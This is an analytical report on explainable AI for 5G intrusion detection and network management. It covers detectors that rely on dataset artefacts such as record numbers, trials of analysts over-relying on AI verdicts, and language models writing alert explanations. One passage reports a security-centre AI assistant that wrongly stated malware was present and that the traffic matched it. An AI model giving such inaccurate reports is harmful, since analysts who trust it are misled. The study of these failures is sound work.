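Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2025 paper describes Offset differently, as the fragmentation offset in the IP header, which shows where a piece of a split packet belongs. They say the dataset's documentation was incomplete, so they had to work out the meaning of the fields themselves. The manual's list of fields includes no fragmentation offset, though it is a natural guess because attackers do sometimes abuse fragmentation. Most traffic isn't fragmented, so such a field would be zero in nearly every row and could hardly separate attacks from benign flows.

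Offset separates benign from attack traffic very well. Samarakoon's team ranked the features by ANOVA F-score, which compares the difference between the benign and attack groups with the variation inside each group. Seq scored highest at 329,589, followed by Offset at 223,792, while mean packet size scored 26,964. The researchers had already removed addresses and ports because these would identify the attacks directly, but they kept Seq and Offset among their final ten features. A random forest using those ten features reached 99.95% accuracy.

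The recording schedule suggests how a record's position could reveal its label. The HTTP flood session lasted 30 minutes, and the attack at the first base station ran from the fifth minute to the fifteenth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phones produce 2,000 records before the attack and the flood then adds 70,000. Nearly every record from number 2,001 to about 72,000 is an attack, and nearly every record outside that range is benign. A tree could get most labels right with two tests on the record number. The merged dataset is messier because it contains many such files with overlapping ranges, but a model with 100 trees can combine position with other features. Test flows come from the same files as training flows, so position can help predict their labels too.

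A detector that relies on the record number would not work in a live network. The number depends on how long the collector has been running, so the same flow could be classified differently after a restart. Once record numbers pass the highest value in the training data, each test on that feature gives the same result for every new flow.

Both explanation methods show that the detector relies heavily on Seq and Offset. In Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's results, Seq has a mean SHAP score of 3.1 to 4.3 depending on the attack type, which multiplies the odds of an attack verdict by roughly 22 to 74. Offset scores between 3.2 and 3.6 for three of the attack types. VoTE-XAI includes Seq in every minimal explanation for seven of the eight attack types and in 85% of those for the eighth, and Offset is nearly as common.

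The researchers explained 11 alerts of each type. A feature in every minimal explanation can clear an alert by itself, so for all 77 alerts of those seven types, some other record number would have turned the verdict to benign. (Nothing guarantees that a collector would ever produce that number.)

SHAP and VoTE-XAI are probably both describing the detector correctly. An explanation that ranks Seq first could score highly on tests of faithfulness and stability, and the agreement between the two methods would look like extra confirmation. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that flaws in the datasets don't matter for their purpose, because they study explanations of alerts and not the quality of detection. That is fair when they compare run times or explanation lengths. It is harder to accept when they treat stable explanations as something a security team can act on, because an analyst can't do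 anything with a record number such as Seq.

This interpretation is based on the documents and needs an experiment to confirm it. Neither Samarakoon's team nor the 2025 comparison reports retraining a detector without the two fields. A simpler test would be to add one million to every record number and run the existing detector again. The traffic would be identical, so any changed verdict would be evidence that the model wrongly relies on record numbers. Retraining without the two fields would show whether accuracy depends on them, though a high score could still come from other artefacts. For example, the 2025 detector also received each flow's start time, and the attacks ran on a fixed timetable.

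These fields may also have affected other studies. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, compared an XGBoost detector with a general-purpose language model on 5G-NIDD, using 20 features chosen with the same statistical test that Samarakoon's team used. If the test ranked the features the same way, Seq and Offset were among the 20. XGBoost made 65 errors on 243,174 flows, while the language model, given no examples, misclassified 35% of its 300 flows. XGBoost would probably have done better anyway, but if those fields were included, it could learn which record numbers belong to attacks and the language model could not. *Network Attack Traffic Detection With Hybrid Quantum-Enhanced Convolution Neural Network* (2025) also uses Offset, as one of 28 features chosen partly by "expert selection".

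### Ports, addresses and other metadata

Some artefacts are much easier to spot. In the PFCP dataset of attacks on the 5G core, SHAP often ranks the source and destination addresses among the top five features. An address in a testbed identifies a particular machine, so an engineer who sees "Src IP" at the top of the ranking should suspect that the detector has memorised which machine was the attacker. In a real core, an intruder who had taken over the session management function would send deletion requests from its legitimate address, so a detector that relied on addresses could miss them.

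The time-to-live of the sender's packets is a less certain case. It ranks third in Samarakoon's list and appears in every minimal explanation for all but one of the 5G-NIDD attack types. The attacking computers reached the base station over Wi-Fi through a separate 5G modem, whereas the phones had 5G built in. If the modem forwarded packets as a router does, it lowered their time-to-live by one, so the detector may partly be recognising the modem.

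Destination port is the best-known shortcut. Attackers in a dataset usually target a few fixed services, so the port number alone can give high accuracy. Removing the number may not be enough. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) replaced each port with one of four broad categories, trained small detectors on one dataset of industrial devices, and tested them on two others. SHAP showed that the two best detectors relied overwhelmingly on the categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training set's attack traffic as in one test set's, and 435 times as common as in the other's.

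Hakim's detectors had few features to choose from. Their 16 inputs covered only port categories, protocols and four connection flags, because the three datasets had no other features in common, and one didn't record the flags. A detector with richer inputs might transfer better, but the problem isn't limited to ports. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (Kostas, Just and Lones, 2024) found that features taken from single packets, including size and timing, can give misleadingly high detection rates that often don't carry over to other datasets.

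Port numbers can also be legitimate evidence, since a flow to a port that no service in the core uses deserves attention. Whether a feature is an artefact depends on why it correlates with the attacks in the data, and neither SHAP nor VoTE-XAI can show why.

### Why a clean result proves little

Jacobs and colleagues argue that one confirmed case of a detector relying on an artefact proves that it can't be trusted, but that failing to find such a case doesn't prove the detector trustworthy. Nobody knows how to prove that an arbitrary model is free of such flaws.

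Their own cases show how a check can miss a flaw. If they had altered only the three bytes in the VPN tree, F1 would not have changed and they might have cleared the detector. A pruned tree leaves out the less common rules, and a flaw may be in one of them. The reviewer also has to recognise the artefact, and one who believes that Offset measures fragmentation will see a plausible sign of an attack. If the check uses only data from the original recordings, a fault in how those were made will look like a property of attacks in general.

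A suspicious feature in an explanation is a reason to test the detector, and only the test can show whether the detector depends on that feature. A short tree doesn't prove that the detector learned the wrong thing, because two well-chosen splits can identify a session-deletion flood. Engineers who reject a trained model can still keep the approach, remove the artefact, record better data and train again. Hakim's experience with port categories suggests they should then repeat the whole check.

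### What an operator needs for the check

The easiest requirement to meet is a definition of every input field, including the tool and version that produced it. Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues, in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, warn that inconsistent feature generation can make detection less accurate and reliable. An operator that buys a detector should ask the vendor for these definitions in the contract, because "Offset" may mean different things in different products.

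Someone also has to know the protocols well enough to question a plausible rule. For the Heartbleed detector, that person had to notice that real attackers have no reason to keep the connection open. In a mobile core, they would need to know which network functions normally exchange deletion requests and how many requests a maintenance shutdown produces. Security analysts may not know this, so the check probably needs a core network engineer as well.

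The third requirement, data from the operator's own network, is the hardest to meet. Trustee doesn't need labels or the original training data, so an operator could use its own traffic to run Trustee on a vendor's detector. But measuring the detector's accuracy requires labels and a realistic mix of traffic. In Hakim's tests, one of the two unfamiliar networks looked harder when there were equal numbers of benign and attack flows, but the other looked harder when the flows were in their natural proportions. Some detectors recovered much better than others after retraining on a small sample from the new network.

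Live traffic contains few confirmed attacks, so engineers also have to stage some in a test network and vary them, for example by slowing a flood, using a different tool or closing a connection early. Replaying recordings from the training set would only repeat the conditions in which the detector already does well.

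## Do explanations help analysts make better decisions?

An explanation helps analysts only if they make more correct decisions with it than with the alert alone, or equally good decisions in less time. To measure this, researchers need alerts whose true cause they know, some analysts who get no explanation, and some cases where the detector is wrong. Without those cases, an explanation that merely persuades analysts to agree with the detector would appear to improve their decisions.

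Such experiments are rare in security. Malamas and Koutras write in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that studies of trust grounded in security operations are limited. The experiments discussed here involved emails, office networks or simulated dashboards, not a mobile operator's alerts.

### What analysts report about explanations

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security centres and interviewed 24. Most of their results are opinions, although the subtitle describes the study as measuring the effects of explainability. Participants said they were willing to accept a less accurate model's output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which should worry operators.

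The researchers propose that trust rises as an explanation gets more detailed, peaks, and then falls when there is too much to take in. They based this curve on interview statements, which they sorted by level of detail and scored for trust. The 20 scores they publish don't show the fall. Statements about little detail average 4.75 out of 10, those about medium detail 6.5, and those about a lot of detail 8.3. The researchers omitted some data to save space, so the fall may be in the rest.

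Rastogi and colleagues also describe a small test in which analysts sorted ten alerts. The average time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with the researchers' own interface, which adjusts the detail to the analyst's role. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 64% of the time with basic explanations and 82% with the new interface, but this match doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. The researchers don't report how many analysts took part or whether their decisions were correct. Both interfaces included explanations, so the test doesn't measure what an explanation adds to a bare alert.

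### A randomised trial with wrong verdicts

The strongest experiment so far is on phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 external security analysts, who each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a text file with its reasons. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, without knowing that an AI had sorted them.

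The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing a few verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The table shows how often analysts judged each type of email correctly.

| Emails in each queue | Agent's verdict | Correct with the agent | Correct without it |
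|---|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| 19 harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| 1 malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| 1 harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |

When results are weighted by the number of emails, analysts with the agent classified about 21 of 25 emails correctly, compared with 17 for analysts without it. Analysts with the agent wrongly flagged fewer legitimate emails, about three per queue instead of seven, but both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails. Analysts with the agent did slightly better on the malicious emails it flagged, though the difference could be chance. They missed 46% of the malicious emails it wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group.

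They weren't necessarily careless, since Bono had correctly told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. Their pay depended partly on speed and partly on a score that gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. Under these incentives, someone short of time did best by agreeing with every "harmless" verdict. An operator that loses far more from a missed attack than from a false alert would need different incentives.

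Bono also calculates that the agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Of that gain, 83% comes from assuming that analysts never look at emails the agent has cleared, and the other 17% comes from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono recommends skipping cleared emails because analysts mostly agree with the agent about them. But analysts who did look at the wrongly cleared emails still caught 54% of them, and skipping cleared emails would mean catching none of these. Microsoft sells the agent, so it has an interest in the result.

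The trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict, and some analysts may never have opened the text file. Separating the two effects would require another group that saw only the verdict. If the reasons raised the share of missed attacks from 36% to 46%, a trial with one wrongly cleared email per analyst would need about 375 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

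A network detector raises no alert for a flow it classifies as benign, so analysts don't see the attacks it misses. The closest parallel to phishing review in a mobile network is a second model that reviews alerts and recommends closing some of them. Over-reliance on that model might be worse than with phishing, because a row of packet statistics is harder for an analyst to judge than a suspicious email.

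### Comparing formats without a control group

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four formats on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants received an AI recommendation for each simulated alert and classified the alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Each participant saw four alerts in each format, for 96 decisions per format.

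| Format | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence display, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants made 17 more correct decisions out of 96 with the best format than with the worst. That is a large difference, but Rajhans included no condition without an explanation, so participants might have done as well with none. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendation was wrong, so some of the gain could come from participants agreeing more often with a recommendation that was usually right.

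Rajhans also reports better "trust calibration" for the formats that produced more correct decisions. The questionnaire behind this measures how much people trust the system, and more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment outside security in which people who received an AI's recommendations with explanations gave it an average trust rating of 3.56, compared with 3.17 for people who received only the recommendations. As the title suggests, such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

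Rajhans's least experienced participants sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. Practitioners were more hesitant about free-form text, although they found it quick to read.

### When do explanations make people agree too easily?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

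Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks that matched their real work. However, Bono's participants were professional analysts doing a common security task for performance pay, and they still missed far more of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

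The effort needed to check the AI's answer may matter more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. This is consistent with the experience of the university security centre where analysts adopted an assistant only after it began attaching screenshots. For a session-deletion flood, an explanation that lists the number of deletion requests first is easy to check if analysts can open the log in one click, whereas one that lists a record number first gives them nothing useful to check.

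*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they must decide before they see its recommendation. An operator could require analysts to decide first on a random sample of alerts. This would take less time than doing so for every alert, and it would show how often analysts change a correct answer to match the AI's wrong verdict.

Explanations can also lead people to reject correct verdicts. In a video-recognition experiment in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants without explanations agreed with the AI about 80% of the time, which matched its accuracy. Participants who saw poor explanations agreed less often, although the AI was equally accurate. An analyst might likewise dismiss a real attack if the explanation ranks an irrelevant feature first.

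*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners that may provide more direct evidence about security analysts, but leaves the experiment to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

### The claim that explanations raised validation from 61% to 94%

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) cite a much larger benefit in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, where they write that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rates from 61% to 94%. They credit this result to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues, 2021), but the 2021 paper contains neither this result nor any experiment with analysts.

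Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which simulates a US Air Force network. They listed the most important features, printed some of the tree's rules and compared its accuracy with that of two other models. One rule flags a connection if its status code meets a certain condition and there were at least 80 connections to the same host in the past two seconds. They argue that security staff could easily understand such rules, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with any staff.

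An increase in the share of alerts that analysts confirm, even if real, is useful only alongside the share of those alerts that are false. If analysts confirm 94% of alerts and a third of those alerts are false, the explanations have made their decisions worse.

### What happens when language models write the explanation?

Language models can make attributions readable by turning a list of scores into sentences. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes one such system by Kaneko and colleagues, which adds protocol information and context to the model's instructions. Analysts judged its explanations of low-level network events more accurate and useful than a baseline model's, but these ratings don't measure how the explanations would affect analysts' decisions.

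In real work at the university security centre, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The analysts chose which tickets to give it, so the saving might not apply to other tickets.

The assistant and the analysts disagreed on seven of the 108 tickets. Each time, the assistant labelled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider six of these to be judgement calls. The seventh was a clear mistake by the assistant. The alert included a background link to a page about a known piece of malware, and the assistant reported that malware as if it were on the computer. It also claimed that the traffic matched the malware's behaviour, and an analyst who had not checked the underlying data could easily have believed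 the report.

Analysts also deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty from 26 of the tickets before filing them. They often had good reasons, but a manager who reads one of those tickets months later won't know that the assistant had expressed uncertainty.

### How much do ExAI5G's 16 rules explain?

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026), in *ExAI5G*, trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on traffic from a 5G testbed with internet-connected devices. The model uses 29 features to classify each record as benign or as one of eight types of attack. The researchers used integrated gradients to score the features and trained a four-level surrogate decision tree. Each of the tree's 16 paths is a rule, and the rules agree with the Transformer on 99.72% of the test records.

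That figure says little about the rarer attacks. Of the 194,829 test records, 194,246 are benign or belong to one of two kinds of flood. The other six attack types have 583 records between them, or 0.30%:

| Rare attack type | Test records |
|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | 392 |
| Man-in-the-middle (intercepting traffic between two parties) | 75 |
| SQL injection (hiding database commands in a web request) | 53 |
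| Brute force (guessing passwords) | 32 |
| Unauthorised data access | 23 |
| Device spoofing | 8 |

The rules disagree with the Transformer on 0.28% of the records, or about 546. If all of those were rare attacks, the rules would fail to match the Transformer on 94% of the rare attacks and still match it on 99.7% of all records.

Sheikhi and colleagues don't break the disagreements down by attack type, but their other results allow a rough check. The Transformer's precision and recall imply that it gave about 764 records one of the six rare labels, some wrongly. A tree that could label traffic only as benign or as one of the two floods would disagree with it on all 764, yet its fidelity would still be 99.6%. The actual rules have only slightly higher fidelity, so they match some of the Transformer's rare labels but could miss most of them.

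A separate four-level tree trained directly on the correct labels had a macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the nine classes, of 0.487. If that tree was nearly perfect on the three common classes, it averaged only about 0.23 on the six rare ones, compared with 0.78 for the Transformer. The surrogate tree has the same depth, so it probably also does poorly on the rare attacks. Analysts may need explanations for these most, because eavesdropping is harder to notice than a flood. Reporting fidelity separately for each attack type would show whether the surrogate is less faithful on the rare ones.

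Sheikhi and colleagues' comparison of a Transformer with a random forest doesn't show that operators must give up accuracy to get explanations. The researchers describe the Transformer's lower accuracy (a macro-F1 of 0.854, against 0.989 for the forest) as a trade-off for transparency. But the Transformer is no easier to read than the forest, and all the readable rules come from a tree that imitates the Transformer. The same procedure could extract rules from the forest, and TreeSHAP could compute the forest's attributions exactly.

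### Readable text about features that may be artefacts

The three features with the highest average attributions in ExAI5G are the time since the start of the capture, the time since the first packet of the connection, and the connection's identifier. Sheikhi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the detector relies on packet timing and data volume, as an expert would expect. But the time since the start of the capture depends on when someone started recording, and the identifier is just a label. Like the record numbers in 5G-NIDD, both could reveal when the attacks took place in the testbed. Engineers could test for this in the same way, by adding a constant to every value.

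The researchers gave four small language models the verdict, the matching rule, and the five most influential features with their values and attributions. They told the models to describe a feature with a positive attribution as "high", "large" or "a key indicator", and one with a negative attribution as "low", "small" or "not a concern".

An attribution's sign shows whether a feature pushed the score towards or away from the verdict, not whether the feature's value is high or low. Three of the four models confused the two in one benign record, where the time since the connection's first packet was 519 seconds, nearly nine minutes, and they called it low. The fourth, Llama, called it high and mentioned a prolonged duration, which describes the traffic better.

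A program measured faithfulness by checking whether the descriptive words matched the signs. For this feature, a text would fail the check if it correctly called 519 seconds long and pass if it called it short. A high score also doesn't ensure that a text interprets the sign correctly. For a flood of messages in MQTT, a lightweight protocol for connected devices, Phi-4 wrote that a feature strongly supported the verdict "due to its negative attribution", which is backwards. Phi-4 still scored 0.98 out of 1 for faithfulness.

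For the same flood, Gemma described the connection identifier 598,269 as a sign of "a high volume of connections". The identifier alone doesn't show this, because a quiet network would reach the same number after enough weeks. Gemma's reading makes some sense if the software numbers connections in order, since the packet arrived 812 seconds into the capture and the number would then imply more than 700 new connections a second across the whole network. Even then, the identifier doesn't show how many connections any one device opened, so an analyst who trusted Gemma's sentence might mistakenly look for a device that had opened hundreds of thousands.

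### Why the AI judge liked the texts more than the experts did

Sheikhi and colleagues asked a larger language model, Llama 3.3, to rate from 1 to 5 how useful each text would be to a security professional. It rated 20 texts from each model. Two security experts, one with more than ten years of experience and the other with five to ten, rated five texts from each model.

| Model that wrote the text | Automatic faithfulness (0–1) | Experts' faithfulness (1–5) | AI judge's actionability (1–5) | Experts' actionability (1–5) |
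|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.94 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 | 0.98 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.99 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The AI judge gave every model a higher score for actionability than the experts did. It ranked Qwen first, while the experts ranked Phi-4 well ahead of Qwen. With only two experts and ten ratings per model, small differences between models mean little, but the 1.1-point gap for Qwen is too large to dismiss.

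The judge had only the text, so it couldn't check whether the values matched the traffic. Its instructions gave the highest score to texts that named a likely attack or a next step, whether or not the evidence supported that claim or advice. A confident mistake such as Gemma's could therefore raise a text's score.

The experts saw only the record's identifier, the predicted class, the name of the model that wrote the text, and the text itself, which limited what they could check. Knowing which model had written a text may have influenced their ratings. The texts they rated covered only benign traffic and the two floods, not eavesdropping or any other rare attack. Nobody asked them to decide whether an alert was real, so their ratings can't show whether the texts improve decisions.

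A text can therefore be faithful to an attribution and still mislead an analyst. It can repeat every sign correctly but misdescribe a value, or accurately report that a feature influenced the detector's verdict when the feature is not evidence of an attack. A stronger language model would probably write better sentences, but the detector would still rely on capture times. Engineers should remove such features before they generate any text, and give the language model a definition and normal range for each remaining feature so that it can tell whether nine minutes is long for that kind of connection. To test whether the text helps, they could give analysts real and false alerts, some with wrong verdicts, and compare the decisions of those who see the text with those who see only the verdict and the raw record.

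## What is feature attribution used for in network management?

Network engineers use attribution methods to find out why a service is getting worse, to decide which measurements to collect, and to understand software that controls the radio network. They can test an explanation by changing a setting and measuring whether the service improves, whereas security analysts often never learn the true cause of an alert.

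Few studies have used this advantage. In the doctoral thesis *Exploring Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Telecommunication Networks*, Barnard (2025) sorts 27 studies by subject, 19 of them outside cybersecurity. According to Barnard, none of the 19 measured how faithful its explanations were; the researchers either assumed the explanations were right or compared them informally with another method's results.

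### Why will a network slice miss its target?

A network slice is a share of a mobile network that an operator reserves for one customer or type of service. A service-level agreement (SLA) states the quality the slice must deliver, and the operator pays a penalty if the slice falls short. In *Explainability Methods for Identifying Root-Cause of SLA Violation Prediction in 5G Network*, Terra, Inam and colleagues (2020) applied several explanation methods to a model that predicts SLA violations. According to Ericsson's white paper *Explainable AI*, which describes this use case, the model used data from the routers between the radio network and the data centre, and the methods included SHAP and LIME.

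Terra and colleagues checked the overall feature rankings with Causal Dataframe, a statistical tool that estimates causal effects from recorded data. Ericsson reports that SHAP gave the best results, both for single predictions and for the model as a whole. Barnard describes the finding more narrowly, saying that SHAP was the most consistent with the causal tool but that the comparison was qualitative. Agreement with the tool is also limited evidence, because recorded data alone is rarely enough to establish causes.

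Terra (2026) later reached a less favourable verdict in a doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Telecommunications*, concluding that the attributions didn't tell engineers how to fix the problem. If SHAP ranks the load on one router first, an engineer still doesn't know how much traffic to move.

Terra, Inam and colleagues (2022), in *Using Counterfactuals to Proactively Solve Service Level Agreement Violations in 5G Networks*, searched for input changes that would turn a predicted violation into a predicted success. They fed the changed inputs back to the model, then adjusted the traffic to match and measured the result. Violations fell by up to 98%. According to the paper's abstract, the test took place in the "real network", but Terra's thesis describes the network as emulated. Terra adds in the thesis that someone has to convert each counterfactual into an action,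 which can be difficult. For example, halving the delay would be a valid counterfactual, but routers have no setting for that.

Other researchers have tried to build knowledge of causes into the diagnosis. *Causal Intervention Sequence Analysis for Fault Tracking in Radio Access Networks* (2025) traces the chain of events from the first anomaly to the violation, though its evidence comes from simulations. *TelcoAgent* (2026) forecasts performance, looks for likely causes in a graph of relationships taken from 3GPP specifications, and recommends configuration changes. It checks the numbers in its text against the computed values before showing the text to the user, which would catch a misquoted figure but not a wrong cause.

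### Why SHAP tends to credit the symptom

The tilt of an antenna affects download speed only indirectly, through coverage, interference and the number of phones a cell serves. *Causal Explanations for Performance in Radio Networks* (Kelen, Kersch and Benczúr, 2022) points out that a model that receives all these measurements will mostly use the ones closest to the outcome. SHAP then assigns high importance to interference and load and little to the tilt, the one an engineer can change directly.

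They demonstrate this with invented data. A, B and C are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, D is their sum, and the target is twice D plus a little noise. A, B and C are the causes, and D is an intermediate result, like load in the antenna example. The table shows the average size of each feature's attribution.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, explained with TreeSHAP | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.793 |
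| Model that learns from the causes first | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.0003 |
| Separate models, with causes always added first | 0.483 | 0.482 | 0.512 | 0 |

The ordinary model needs only D, so the causes get almost no attribution. The last row uses Asymmetric SHAP, a variant that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kelen and colleagues train a separate model for each set of features this requires.

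The researchers then applied both methods to measurements from real radio cells at 15-minute intervals. The importance of the phones' distance from the base station rose from 0.17 with the ordinary model to 0.91 with separate models, although cell load remained the largest factor. The engineer has to supply the causal order, and the scores depend on it. Distance scored 1.34 when the researchers placed it before load and 0.47 when they placed it after. The dataset contained no cell settings, so none of these methods could have identified antenna tilt as the cause of a slowdown.

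### Grouping faults across many cells

In *Unraveling the root causes of faults in mobile communications*, Cilínio, Pereira and colleagues (2024) used attributions to sort faults into types. They collected 223 performance indicators every hour for 28 days from 51 cells of a live 4G network. They counted an hour as faulty if the average download speed per user was below 7 Mbps, as it was in 23% of the records. LightGBM, a tree-based model similar to XGBoost, identified the faulty hours with an F1 of 0.88.

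The researchers computed SHAP values for every record, compressed them to two coordinates and ran a clustering program. It found four groups of faults:

| Share of faults | Typical conditions | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Poor radio quality | Adjust the antennas' tilt or direction |
| 37% | Poor radio quality, very few users | Study base-station records and measure the signal on site |
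| 26% | Many users, little spare capacity | Wait, and add cells or carriers if radio quality worsens |
| 23% | Little spare capacity, many failed handovers | Wait, and adjust handover settings if radio quality worsens |

The same plot made from the raw indicators showed no clear structure. Part of this difference is expected because SHAP values add up to the model's output, so records that the model classifies as faulty tend to end up away from healthy ones. The split into four fault types is more informative than this separation.

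Cilínio and colleagues, however, obtained the diagnoses by comparing a handful of indicators, chosen by the operator's engineers, across the groups, rather than from SHAP. Engineers checked some results by hand, but limited access to the network prevented a large-scale test in real time, so it isn't known whether the proposed responses would work.

### Which indicators are worth collecting?

Applications on the RAN intelligent controller depend on indicators from the base stations. *ColO-RAN* (2021) notes that the open radio specifications allow more than 400 indicators but don't list the ones a learned application should use. Each indicator takes up capacity on the link to the controller.

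In *Leveraging Explainable AI for Reducing Queries of Performance Indicators in Open RAN*, Tassie, Kim and colleagues tried to shorten the list of indicators with SHAP. Their neural network used 17 indicators to distinguish video streaming, video chat, text messaging and idle periods. They ranked the indicators by average SHAP value, kept the top few and retrained the network. The table shows the network's accuracy, averaged over three observation lengths.

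| Indicators kept | Accuracy | Points below the full set |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 87.1% | 0 |
| Top 12 | 71.5% | 15.6 |
| Top 10 | 76.7% | 10.4 |
| Top 8 | 80.3% | 6.8 |
| Top 5 | 78.0% | 9.1 |
| Top 4 | 76.0% | 11.1 |

The abstract reports up to 33% less control traffic with a 7% loss of accuracy, but these figures come from different set-ups. The 33% is an estimate for 20 phones on an encrypted link, using four indicators chosen by a second method that picks the top indicator for each class. The 7% loss is for the eight top-ranked indicators overall and the longest observation time. Accuracy fell by 11 points with the top four. Keeping eight indicators shrank the typical message for one phone from 280 to 240 bytes, or 14%.

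The model did worse with the top 10 or 12 indicators than with the top 8. Tassie and colleagues suggest the additional indicators harm the model because their average SHAP values are negative, but the full model includes them all and is the most accurate. A negative SHAP value means an indicator lowered a class's score, which helps when that class is the wrong one. At the shortest observation time, eight indicators picked at random did better than the top eight, although the researchers made only one random selection.

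SHAP describes how much one trained model uses each indicator. An indicator's importance to the task is how much accuracy the best available model would lose without it. The two can differ because indicators overlap. For example, download speed and packet count might carry nearly the same information, while upload queue length carries something else. If the model relies most on the first two, keeping only those would retain redundant information and lose what the queue length adds. A retrained model may also find patterns that the original never used, so the original ranking can't predict how well it will perform.

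An engineer therefore has to measure how much performance is lost each time inputs are removed. *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* (2025) does this for models that allocate radio capacity to vehicles. It masks the lowest-ranked inputs a few at a time, re-evaluates the trained models, and uses a set tolerance to decide how many inputs to keep. The test runs on stored observations, so it can't show how different decisions would have changed the traffic that followed. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) keeps the radio-beam measurements that make up a chosen share of the total SHAP values. Measurements that account for 90% of the attribution may not preserve 90% of the performance, so this method also needs a test of performance after inputs are removed.

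*DRST* (2025) selects features before running SHAP rather than after. It uses the model's gradients to reduce 42 features to 10, which cut SHAP's run time on 100 samples from 2,400 seconds to 170. The explanation can't include any of the discarded features, even if one of them was the cause.

### Explaining a model that reserves capacity

Some models allocate network capacity. Barnard studied a simple case in which a company rents a slice and can either book guaranteed capacity in advance or rely on a cheaper share of leftover capacity. A neural network sets the next booking from six inputs: recent demand, traffic carried on leftover capacity, undelivered traffic, the number of users, the time of day and the time of week.

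SHAP suits this model because the inputs have familiar names and the attributions are in units of capacity. In an example from the thesis, recent demand raises a booking by 12 Mb and undelivered traffic lowers it by 8 Mb. Plotting each input against its SHAP values also helped Barnard find flaws in an early version of the model. However, the right booking depends partly on how much the slice's competitors book. SHAP can't show this effect because competitors' bookings are not among the model's inputs.

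Barnard also tested whether the explanations were faithful by replacing features with their averages in order of importance. Faithfulness scores usually show only which of two methods is better, so Barnard proposed trying every ranking to find the best attainable score. With six inputs there are 720 rankings, not counting the signs of the attributions. This gives a fixed standard, but trying every ranking is infeasible for a detector with 83 features.

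### Why SHAP struggled with a radio controller

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. For each of three slices, the controller decides how many blocks of radio capacity to reserve and which of three rules to use for sharing them among users. Before each decision, an autoencoder compresses 90 measurements into nine numbers, which are the controller's only input.

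SHAP identified which of the nine compressed numbers mattered, but an engineer can't interpret those numbers. It was also slow, taking 26 hours for half-hour experiments with four or more users. Fiandrino and colleagues also trained decision-tree models to imitate the controller, but these matched its actions only 19% to 59% of the time.

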